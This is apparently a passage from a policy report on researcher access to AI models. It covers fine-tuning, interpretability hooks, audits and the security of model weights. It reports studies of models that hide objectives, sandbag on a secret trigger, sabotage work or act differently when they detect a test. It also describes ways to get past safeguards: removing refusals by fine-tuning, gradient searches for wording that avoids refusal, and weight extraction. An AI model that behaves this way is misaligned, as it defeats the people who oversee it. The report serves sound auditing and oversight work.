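Since then, providers have gone from restricting probabilities to withholding them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced probabilities as a new feature of Google's Gemini models on its Vertex AI service. A year later, a user asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this was intended. OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't return them while reasoning is switched on, and users of GPT-6 Astra can't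 switch it off. The 2024 attack is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for Google, which launched the feature more than a year after learning of the attack. Researchers have lost a measurement on the newest models that any paying customer could make on older ones. A developer could restore the probabilities for vetted researchers without also giving them logit bias.

### Without refusals and without filters

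OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The specialists scored how much the models could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They would have learned almost nothing about a model's knowledge if it had refused every such request.

Testers can measure how much protection the filters add by switching them off. With both options, they can separate the effect of the model's trained refusals from that of the filters around it. The table uses invented numbers for the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer.

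| Version of the model | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with trained refusals | Not yet measured | 5% |
| Helpful-only | 2% | 100% |

The refusals miss 5% of the requests and the filters miss 2%. If these failures were independent, only 0.1% of the requests would get past both. But if the disguises that get past the filters also get past the refusals, the figure could be as high as 2%, twenty times worse. Finding the actual figure requires testing the normal model directly with its filters on. Because the failures are rare, this takes many queries, so a tester without a high rate limit might never find out, even with every other access option.

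Both options create a risk that testers will misuse their access. A helpful-only model with no filters will help with whatever they ask, and anyone who studies the filters closely learns how to get past them. Monitoring would normally be the remaining defence. However, OpenAI has sometimes agreed to keep none of a tester's data, which can protect confidential test questions but also prevents staff from checking later what someone asked. A developer that provides an unfiltered model, allows close study of its filters and keeps no data is relying almost entirely on its choice of testers.

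### Copying a model through its answers

A user can copy much of what a model can do from its answers, without access to its probabilities or internals. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the technique is "not inherently nefarious" and that major companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do this without permission by sending a very large number of prompts and keeping the answers. The resulting student has its own weights and some of the teacher's abilities, but not necessarily the teacher's refusals.

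Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using the outputs of its Claude models to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest researcher could easily exceed in a single evaluation, so a limit on each account would have hindered researchers more than the copiers. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and many variations on the same prompt.

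Hiding Claude's reasoning didn't fully protect it either. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This written reasoning may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it can still serve as training data.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also said Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling such campaigns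 "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them, and reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. The agencies and Anthropic agree about three of the companies, but this is weak corroboration if the agencies relied on Anthropic's data.

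The effect of this on safety is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, though Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for controls on chip exports. A more specific worry for staged release is that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights, so abilities that a US developer meant to share only through queries could partly end up in files that anyone can download. Keeping a model in the query tier may therefore only delay the spread of its abilities.

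Defences against distillation also burden researchers. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, so it tightened verification on all three. The agencies suggested that providers quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, while telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change. But providers can only tell the researchers they know about. An academic who runs thousands of repetitive prompts from an ordinary account looks a lot like a distiller, and might publish results based on answers that the provider had secretly made worse.

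Providers that alter a model's behaviour to frustrate distillation may not be able to keep this secret for long from the companies they target. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies tried to work out whether providers had made such changes. A provider that makes them should register researchers' accounts and promise in writing not to alter the answers those accounts receive, because otherwise nobody can rely on measurements made through its API.

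### How a fine-tuning job runs

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of hosted fine-tuning, the researcher uploads a file of example requests with the answers they want. The provider checks the file, perhaps screens it for harmful content, and starts training. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that is higher when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens of the desired answer. A token given a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one given 0.5 adds about 0.7. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over the whole file, often several times.

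Many services leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of extra ones, so a single copy of the large model can serve thousands of customers. When training ends, the provider saves the tuned model under a new name and may test it before letting the researcher query it like any other model.

Other kinds of training give the researcher more freedom.

| Kind of training | What the researcher supplies | What the model learns to do |
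|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Requests and the desired answers | Imitate those answers |
| Reinforcement | Tasks and a way to score attempts | Whatever earns a high score |
| Custom-loss | Data and a formula for the loss | Whatever makes that loss low |

Supervised training requires the researcher to supply examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning removes that requirement. For example, a program can check that a piece of code works even if the researcher couldn't have written it, so the model can discover solutions the researcher doesn't know. A custom loss lets the researcher pursue several aims at once. Adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers to everyday questions, for instance, could produce a model that differs from the original in only one respect. A safety team might use this to plant a hidden behaviour and test whether auditors can find it, but someone else could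 use it to make a harmful model look normal.

Thinking Machines lets users choose their own data, loss functions and training loops through Tinker, its fine-tuning service.

### What tuning shows about hidden ability

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model hides or rarely uses, but it can also create one. Suppose a model scores 20% on a difficult chemistry test, then 70% after a researcher trains it on 5,000 worked chemistry problems. The researcher can't tell whether the model was underperforming before or learned some chemistry from the training.

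A better experiment would use training data with no chemistry in it, such as 100 careful, complete answers to history questions. If the chemistry score still rose to 70%, the model must already have had most of the knowledge, because the history answers couldn't have supplied it. (All these numbers are invented.) The first experiment is still useful for estimating what a user with the same data could turn the model into, which is the relevant question if the developer plans to offer fine-tuning to the public.

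Charnock and colleagues value fine-tuning because it gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. Strictly, a fine-tuning result is a minimum, since someone with more data, money or skill might get more out of the model. Evaluators can treat it as a limit only if they have tried about as hard as a serious attacker would, which is difficult for outsiders. When OpenAI ran worst-case fine-tuning tests before releasing its gpt-oss weights, it asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than repeat the tests, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure to do so. The assessors' comments changed the tests, but the assessors did not estimate the limit independently.

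### How tuning weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Even ordinary-looking training examples can weaken them, sometimes without the user intending it. Research cited by Thinking Machines found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which may help explain why further training disturbs refusals so easily.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more knowledgeable. In 2026, Thinking Machines trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and remained comparable to other open models. This is reassuring about Inkling, which the company says is not among the most capable models, but it is little evidence about a stronger model, which might give more dangerous help once its refusals were removed.

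Thinking Machines ranks hosted fine-tuning as a greater misuse risk than query access but a smaller one than released weights, because the provider can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. That ranking is reasonable, but it depends on how well those controls work.

**Screening the data** catches users who upload obviously harmful examples, but it misses data that looks innocent and does the same damage. It works best for supervised training. In reinforcement training, the uploaded file may contain only tasks, and the harm may lie in the program that scores the attempts, while with a custom loss, the harm may lie in the formula. Screening can also block legitimate work, because researchers studying how refusals fail may have to train on examples that a filter would reject.

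**Testing the tuned model** catches damage whatever its cause, which makes it a better control than screening. A provider can send the same harmful requests to the model before and after training and compare the answers. One OpenAI customer reported a job that kept failing during an automated check on refusals, so at least one large provider has done something like this. But the test covers only what the provider thinks to ask. If a tuned model refuses all of 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If it misbehaves only when a request contains a particular phrase, the provider could send 300,000 requests without finding the problem.

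**Monitoring** examines how people use the tuned model. Filters that run outside the model still operate after fine-tuning has removed its refusals, so a provider should never switch them off merely because a customer has paid for a tuned version. But a provider may have built its filters around the original model's writing style, which fine-tuning can change, and a user can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

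**Revocation** stops further use of the tuned model, but the user keeps its past answers, the training data and the knowledge of what worked. They might try the same data on another provider's service, or on an open model, where nobody can stop them. Charnock and colleagues worry about evaluators' datasets leaking for this reason. When a service tunes a model whose weights are already public, as Inkling's are, its controls protect much less, because the user could train a downloaded copy instead.

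Together the four controls can make hosted fine-tuning much safer than releasing weights, especially for a small group of known researchers. But passing the first two does not prove that a tuned model is safe.

### What developers offer now

A mid-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that several companies offered fine-tuning, mostly of older or smaller models. Anthropic offered it for Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon, and Google offered it for Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI offered it for GPT-4o and offered reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini. The comparison listed no fine-tuning of xAI's frontier models.

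OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a researcher who tunes one of them on the last permitted day will have little more than a week to study the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide special capacity. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for the tuned version of o4-mini.

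Retiring a model also affects research done by querying it. OpenAI will shut down o3 on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders will need a special arrangement to repeat the experiments in which Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning about whether it was being tested.

OpenAI gives selected assessors more access than its customers get. For GPT-5, these assessors received early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and some of the company's own test results. By default, though, OpenAI provides models close to the public product, and it grants deeper access when an evaluation requires it. In a separate programme, *Early access for safety testing*, the company invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to study its next frontier models.

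The selected assessors also accept limits on what they can publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released treat outputs from unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to submit research for the company's written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and payment never depends on the results. METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have all published work after such a review. A researcher with an ordinary account has weaker evidence but needs no such approval to publish an unwelcome finding.

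Tinker offers the greatest freedom to fine-tune, and Thinking Machines has said it will fund safety research through a grant programme. That should help researchers who study fine-tuning in general, but they can't use Tinker to find out how easily fine-tuning removes GPT-6 Astra's refusals, or what the model could do without them. To answer those questions, OpenAI would have to run the tests itself or let a few outsiders fine-tune the model on its servers, with the filters and monitoring still on.

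## Interpretability access: studying a model's internals without holding its weights

To study a model's internals, researchers need access to its computation while it runs. An interpretability hook is a point in that computation where their code can read the activations, change them before the model continues, or compute gradients. Anyone who has downloaded a model can add hooks with a few lines of code. Hosted access to internals lets researchers add them to a model that runs on someone else's servers.

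### A remote experiment from start to finish

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a public service that offers hooks on large open-weight models. NNsight is the software on the researcher's computer, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs the models. One of their examples makes a small Llama model reverse its meaning:

1. The researcher writes a short program that gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and places a hook in a middle layer. At the hook, the program sets three neurons to 10. It also asks to save the model's final output.
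2. NNsight doesn't run these instructions. It records them as a graph, which lists each operation and what it depends on, and sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes the graph to machines that already have the model loaded.
4. The model processes the prompt as usual until it reaches the hook. The server sets the three neurons to 10, and the model continues from the altered values.
5. The researcher's computer downloads the saved output, in which the model's next word is "lie" instead of "truth".

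In this experiment, the activations stayed on the server because the researcher didn't ask to save them. A developer offering hooks on a secret model would have to decide which values a researcher may save.

Hosting also spares researchers the cost of running the model themselves. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. But NDIF doesn't offer closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt their design, and Anthropic already had an internal tool, Garçon, for hooking into its large models. Garçon runs any code a researcher writes, so researchers can't safely share a running model and each needs a separate one. NDIF accepts only graphs of known operations, which lets many researchers share a model.

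### Reading, altering and computing gradients

Suppose a layer's activation is just two numbers, (3, 1), and a researcher wants to know whether the model represents the conversation as a test. They record activations while telling the model in some prompts that it is talking to an evaluator and in others that it is talking to a real user. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, say (0.6, 0.8). A simple detector that uses such a direction is called a linear probe.

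Reading the activation along this direction gives a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A high score suggests that the model has detected a test, but doesn't show that this affects its behaviour.

Altering the activation can show that. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero on the probe. If the model then misbehaves where it had behaved well, whatever the researcher removed was influencing it. Pushing activations along a direction is called steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies steering to six open models, scaling each push to the average size of the activations in the layer being steered.

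Researchers can use **gradients** to estimate the effect of small changes without making them. If the gradient of the model's score for a harmful answer is (−2, 0.5), raising the activation's first number by 0.01 lowers that score by about 0.02. Along the probe's direction, the slope is −2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.8, so removing all 2.6 units should raise the score by about 2.1. Such estimates are reliable only for small changes, so the researcher would still need to alter the activation to check this one. But one backward pass gives the gradients at every hook, while altering activations tests only one change at a time.

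Altering a model's internals can be very effective when researchers know what to alter. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting hidden objectives in two open models, including promoting a made-up dessert brand and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. When the internal features tied to each objective were suppressed, the share of test answers showing it fell from 100% to zero. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, so the experiment would have failed on a host that allowed changes only at that stage.

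### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors usually don't know what to alter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden problem. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

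This shows that an audit can succeed even when a model has been trained to resist it. But four teams provide only weak evidence about which kind of access matters most, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

AI agents can attempt the same challenge repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving it to an agent with chat access, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to its success. However, Anthropic had also used this challenge while developing the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

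A newer tool reduced the need for training data, which developers are often unwilling to share. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation *h* in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

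error = ‖*h* − reconstruction‖²

A description that omits important information makes the reconstruction worse. Agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives on the Marks model and could succeed without seeing its training data.

The tool also helped staff investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led staff to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. But the descriptions can include invented details, such as a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them with other methods.

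### When internals add little

Broader comparisons are less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator with only chat access identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the models' internals. With this tool, a helper model writes many passages of plain text, without the usual chat formatting, for the target model to continue.

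White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they lowered success by about 4 percentage points. Some tools produced so many false leads that the investigator neglected better ones. A developer could therefore improve many audits within the query tier by letting testers turn off the chat formatting and write the start of the model's answer.

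*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could tell which models were hiding their abilities. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed unless the input contained a secret trigger. In the first phase, the auditors could query the models and read their activations, but couldn't train the models or use gradients. They judged only one of the five correctly, and the only model they considered fit to deploy was one of the two sandbaggers.

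A probe had correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger, but probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as using double negatives, that the red team had trained into other models, so the auditors didn't rely on them. In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models and caught the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five correctly. Later analysis found that training on a single correct answer to the relevant test restored both sandbaggers' full performance. Hosted fine-tuning may therefore help more than hooks in detecting hidden abilities, although models that sandbag for their own reasons might be harder to unlock.

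Hooks disappoint partly because a tool can show what a model is processing without showing what drives its decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For each decision, a model received ten facts, such as whether logging was switched on, and its rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation.

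An AI investigator then saw ten decisions and tried to predict others. When a model's explanations were honest, questioning it worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, gradients improved the investigator's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were present. The study tested simple rules in a model with 2 billion parameters, but its results are a good reason for developers to offer auditors gradients as well as activations.

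All of these studies used planted behaviours. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding mistake. They asked AI agents to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Agents that could read the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript, even though the three tools they used had all helped in earlier games with planted behaviours.

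The test is somewhat unfavourable to internals, because anyone with query access could make the edit and see what happened. Anthropic's published safety reports use these tools mainly where no such check exists. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Auditors could also have one person work from the transcript alone, so that readers of the audit can tell what the internals added.

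Auditors may not need access to a model's internals when it makes little effort to hide its misbehavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor identified all five correctly from transcripts of an automated agent's conversations with them. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because a few incriminating transcripts were overlooked among thousands.

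Hooks are therefore most useful for suggesting what to investigate and for testing a suspicion by changing the model. An audit that uses them and finds nothing is still only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Evaluation awareness and Apollo's case

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a whole set of tests unusable. Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone, according to its safety report (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often written that it suspected a test, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour in those scenarios to represent what it would do in real situations.

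Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions testing in its visible reasoning, but this count can fall while awareness rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Claude models. When asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and the newer Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share of conversations in which the model brought up testing unprompted fell from 11% to 2.3%.

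Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) builds its case for access to internals on this gap:

1. A model that can deceive people and recognise tests might behave well only while someone is testing it.
2. Its visible reasoning reveals awareness only if the model writes it down, and safety training may teach it to write down less.
3. Training can change what a model writes more easily than it can hide what the model represents internally.
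4. Evaluators should therefore get activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging, even if the model rarely mentions tests.

UK AISI's comparison and the gap Anthropic found between Mythos Preview's activations and its written reasoning give the second step good support. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that Anthropic's tool for describing activations also found signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. One would expect this difference if the tool was detecting something real.

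The third step is less secure. Taylor's red team disrupted probes by giving models odd habits, without training against the probes. Donnelly and colleagues then tested detection more directly by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The researchers used the symbol to decide which answers to label as aware. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the instructions described the conversation as an evaluation, so its use did depend on what the model had been told about its situation.

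They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They tested ten linear probes, 22 measures of which words an activation was pushing the model towards, and another model trained to answer questions about activations. They had built all of these tools on the original Qwen model, so that the tools couldn't simply learn to recognise the symbol. None was reliable. Better tools might work, and these might perform better on other models, but a developer shouldn't treat a probe that detects nothing as proof that a model is unaware.

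Apollo's case for altering activations is stronger than its case for reading them. Evaluators don't need to detect awareness of being tested in each conversation if they can suppress it and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same steering controls as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that the controls are unnecessary or that something else works equally well. This is reasonable because the company has already built the controls. But if steering makes no difference, the steering direction may simply have been wrong.

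### What hooks can give away

Activations take up far more space than text. For example, a model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, each stored in two bytes, produces 2 megabytes of activations per token. A transcript of 100,000 tokens, which is less than a megabyte of text, therefore produces 200 gigabytes. A conventional model of this shape has roughly 120 billion weights, which take up 240 gigabytes. Saving the activations from two such transcripts would take more space than the weights, so security staff who watch for large transfers couldn't easily tell a researcher's download from theft of the weights.

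Hooks can also reveal weights directly. If a researcher sets the inputs of the artificial neuron described earlier, with weights 0.5 and −1, to 1 and 0, the activation will be 0.5, which is the first weight. Setting them to 0 and 1 gives the second. A researcher who can only read the inputs and activation would need two ordinary examples and some simple algebra. The gradient of the activation with respect to the inputs gives both weights at once. The same methods work on any linear step in a large model if the researcher has hooks on both sides of it. A host can make this much harder by offering hooks only at points separated by several non-linear steps.

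Some knowledge helps attackers even if they never get the weights. With gradients, a researcher can find which changes to a request's wording would make the model less likely to refuse it, and repeat until the model complies. The result is ordinary text that might also work on the public version. Altering an activation, by contrast, has an effect only where the attacker has a hook. Charnock and colleagues put activations and gradients in the same access level, AL3, but a developer might reasonably let more people read activations than compute gradients.

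Evaluators who work for several companies could also pass on design ideas without meaning to, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

### The evaluator's own secrets

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous to leak. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to withhold.

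They compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and steering position. An AI developer might not need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is happening and controls the model throughout.

Hooks make the problem worse, because the developer can see from an evaluator's code exactly which activations the evaluator examines. Earlier work cited by Taylor and colleagues found that models can be trained to evade such detectors. A developer that saw an evaluator's probe could therefore, in principle, train the next model to pass it without fixing the underlying behaviour.

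Developers have reasons to watch evaluators' work. They need to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and protecting what they learn, and they may also be able to help. After an early outside audit, Anthropic said it could have made the auditors more successful if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could get much of the same benefit by telling evaluators more about the model, which preserves the evaluators' independence.

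### Technical ways to protect both sides

A developer can promise not to keep records of a test, but the evaluator has no way to check. Technical arrangements can reduce how much each side has to trust the other.

| Arrangement | Can the evaluator copy the model? | Can the developer see the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted hooks | Partly, depending on what the host lets out | Yes |
| Evaluator's code, approved and run by the developer | Only if reviewers miss something | Yes |
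| Secure enclave | No, if the protection holds | No, if the protection holds |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes, in the schemes proposed so far |
| Neutral intermediary | Only if the intermediary allows it | Only if the intermediary allows it |

**Hosted hooks** are the most practical choice today for experiments that read and alter activations. The host can run the computations on its own servers and return only the results. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day per account, a researcher studying the illustrative model above could download full activations for 500 tokens or two-byte probe scores for 500 million. Copying all 240 gigabytes of the model's weights would take one account at least 240 days. Fifty accounts working together could do it in five, so the host also needs to limit total downloads across accounts.

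A company would need to change the NNsight design before using it for a model whose architecture is secret. Researchers first download a version of the model without its weights, which their software uses to find where hooks can go, and this version would reveal the architecture. The company could instead offer a fixed menu of hooks with neutral names, which would protect the architecture but rule out experiments the company hadn't anticipated.

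**Approved code** gives the developer more control, since staff read each program before running it. The review takes staff time, slows research that depends on trying many small variations, and reveals the evaluator's methods to the developer.

**Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a computer chip that run agreed code on data that neither the developer nor the evaluator can inspect from outside. In principle, the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the tests, and only the agreed results come out. Bucknall and colleagues describe a proof-of-concept trial that kept the weights secret but revealed the architecture to the evaluators, and it ran only a benchmark. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time. The trial doesn't establish that an enclave can yet support weeks of open-ended work on a frontier model's internals.

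**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a developer prove that it ran an agreed calculation correctly without revealing the weights. This could stop a company from submitting one model for testing and releasing another, provided it also proves that the two match. Large models make this difficult because the proof has to cover every operation, and a model with 120 billion weights performs roughly 240 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. Charnock and colleagues say that both proofs and enclaves probably need to become more efficient at large calculations before people can rely on them at scale. The proposed schemes also assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they don't hide the evaluator's questions from the developer.

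**A neutral intermediary** could hold the evaluator's tests and supervise the experiments without new cryptography. It would see both sides' secrets, so both would have to trust it, and the developer would have to give up some control over its model. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult. As a smaller step that developers could take now, they suggest giving every version of a model a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Evaluators could then state exactly which version they tested, and customers could check whether they are using the same one.

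## Weights: copies for selected researchers or for everyone

A researcher who holds a model's weights can read or change any of its internal activations, train it on any data and keep the tests secret from the developer. A developer can give copies of the weights to a few chosen laboratories or publish them for everyone. Sharing with a few laboratories brings fewer of the benefits of publication, and a single leak makes the weights public anyway.

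### Which research needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. In 258 of them, the researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. The table lists these uses, with a rough judgement of whether a willing host could support each one. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers involved several uses.

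| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Could a host offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly, if researchers can choose the training method |
| Examining internals | 27% | Mostly, through hooks |
| Compressing the model to run on less hardware | 27% | Partly |
| Other changes, such as a new way of handling long texts | 16% | Partly |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text | 8% | Yes, at high cost |
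| Combining models | 8% | Only if the host holds all of them |
| Testing how models run on different hardware | 1% | No |

Researchers did far less with closed models. In 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, they did almost nothing but prompt the models. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data and offered only a few training settings.

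The count left out papers that only prompted open models, so the 67% doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI research needs weights. The researchers also judged whether work "required" weights based on the services that companies sold at the time. They acknowledge that companies could offer much more through an API. Hosted hooks and custom training already cover a good part of the two largest uses.

Some research would still require a copy of the weights. To test a model on a phone, researchers have to put it there, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside server. Researchers with weights can also publish an altered model for others to build on. In one case from the CSET sample, university researchers modified GPT-2 to process long texts faster, and at least seven other papers in the sample used their method.

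Researchers have to change a model's weights to find out whether it hides an objective or how easily its refusals can be removed, but they don't need their own copy to do this. With their own copy, they need nobody's permission and can repeat an experiment after the developer retires the model. Others can check the result only if they can get the same weights, which is a stronger reason to publish the weights than to send them to selected researchers.

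### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. By the middle of March, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

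The leak led to no known disaster, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so we can infer little from this about the effects of leaking a model that can break into computer networks. Still, the application form and licence failed to keep the weights within the approved group for even two weeks.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, which it blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. The leaked copy carried a watermark. If each recipient's copy has a different mark, the developer may be able to trace a leak. That might deter some people from leaking, but the developer can't get the weights back once they are out.

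### How secure a copy is

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights from theft. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a system would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
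| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are no safer than the least secure place that stores them. If a developer at SL4 sends copies to university laboratories at SL2, a skilled criminal group can attack a university instead. RAND advised keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is hard to reconcile with sending them to dozens of laboratories.

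### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that 50 laboratories hold copies and that each has a 2% chance of a leak in any year, independently of the others. (The 2% is illustrative.) Each laboratory then has a 98% chance of getting through the year safely, and the chance that at least one doesn't is

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

The chance of at least one leak rises to about 95% over three years. To keep the yearly chance down to 5%, every laboratory would have to cut its own risk twentyfold, to about 0.1%.

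Real laboratories aren't fully independent. They may all run the same server software, and a flaw in it could expose many of them at once. Shared causes like this make leaks cluster, which lowers the chance of at least one leak in a given year. In the extreme case, where all 50 laboratories leak together or not at all, the chance falls to 2%.

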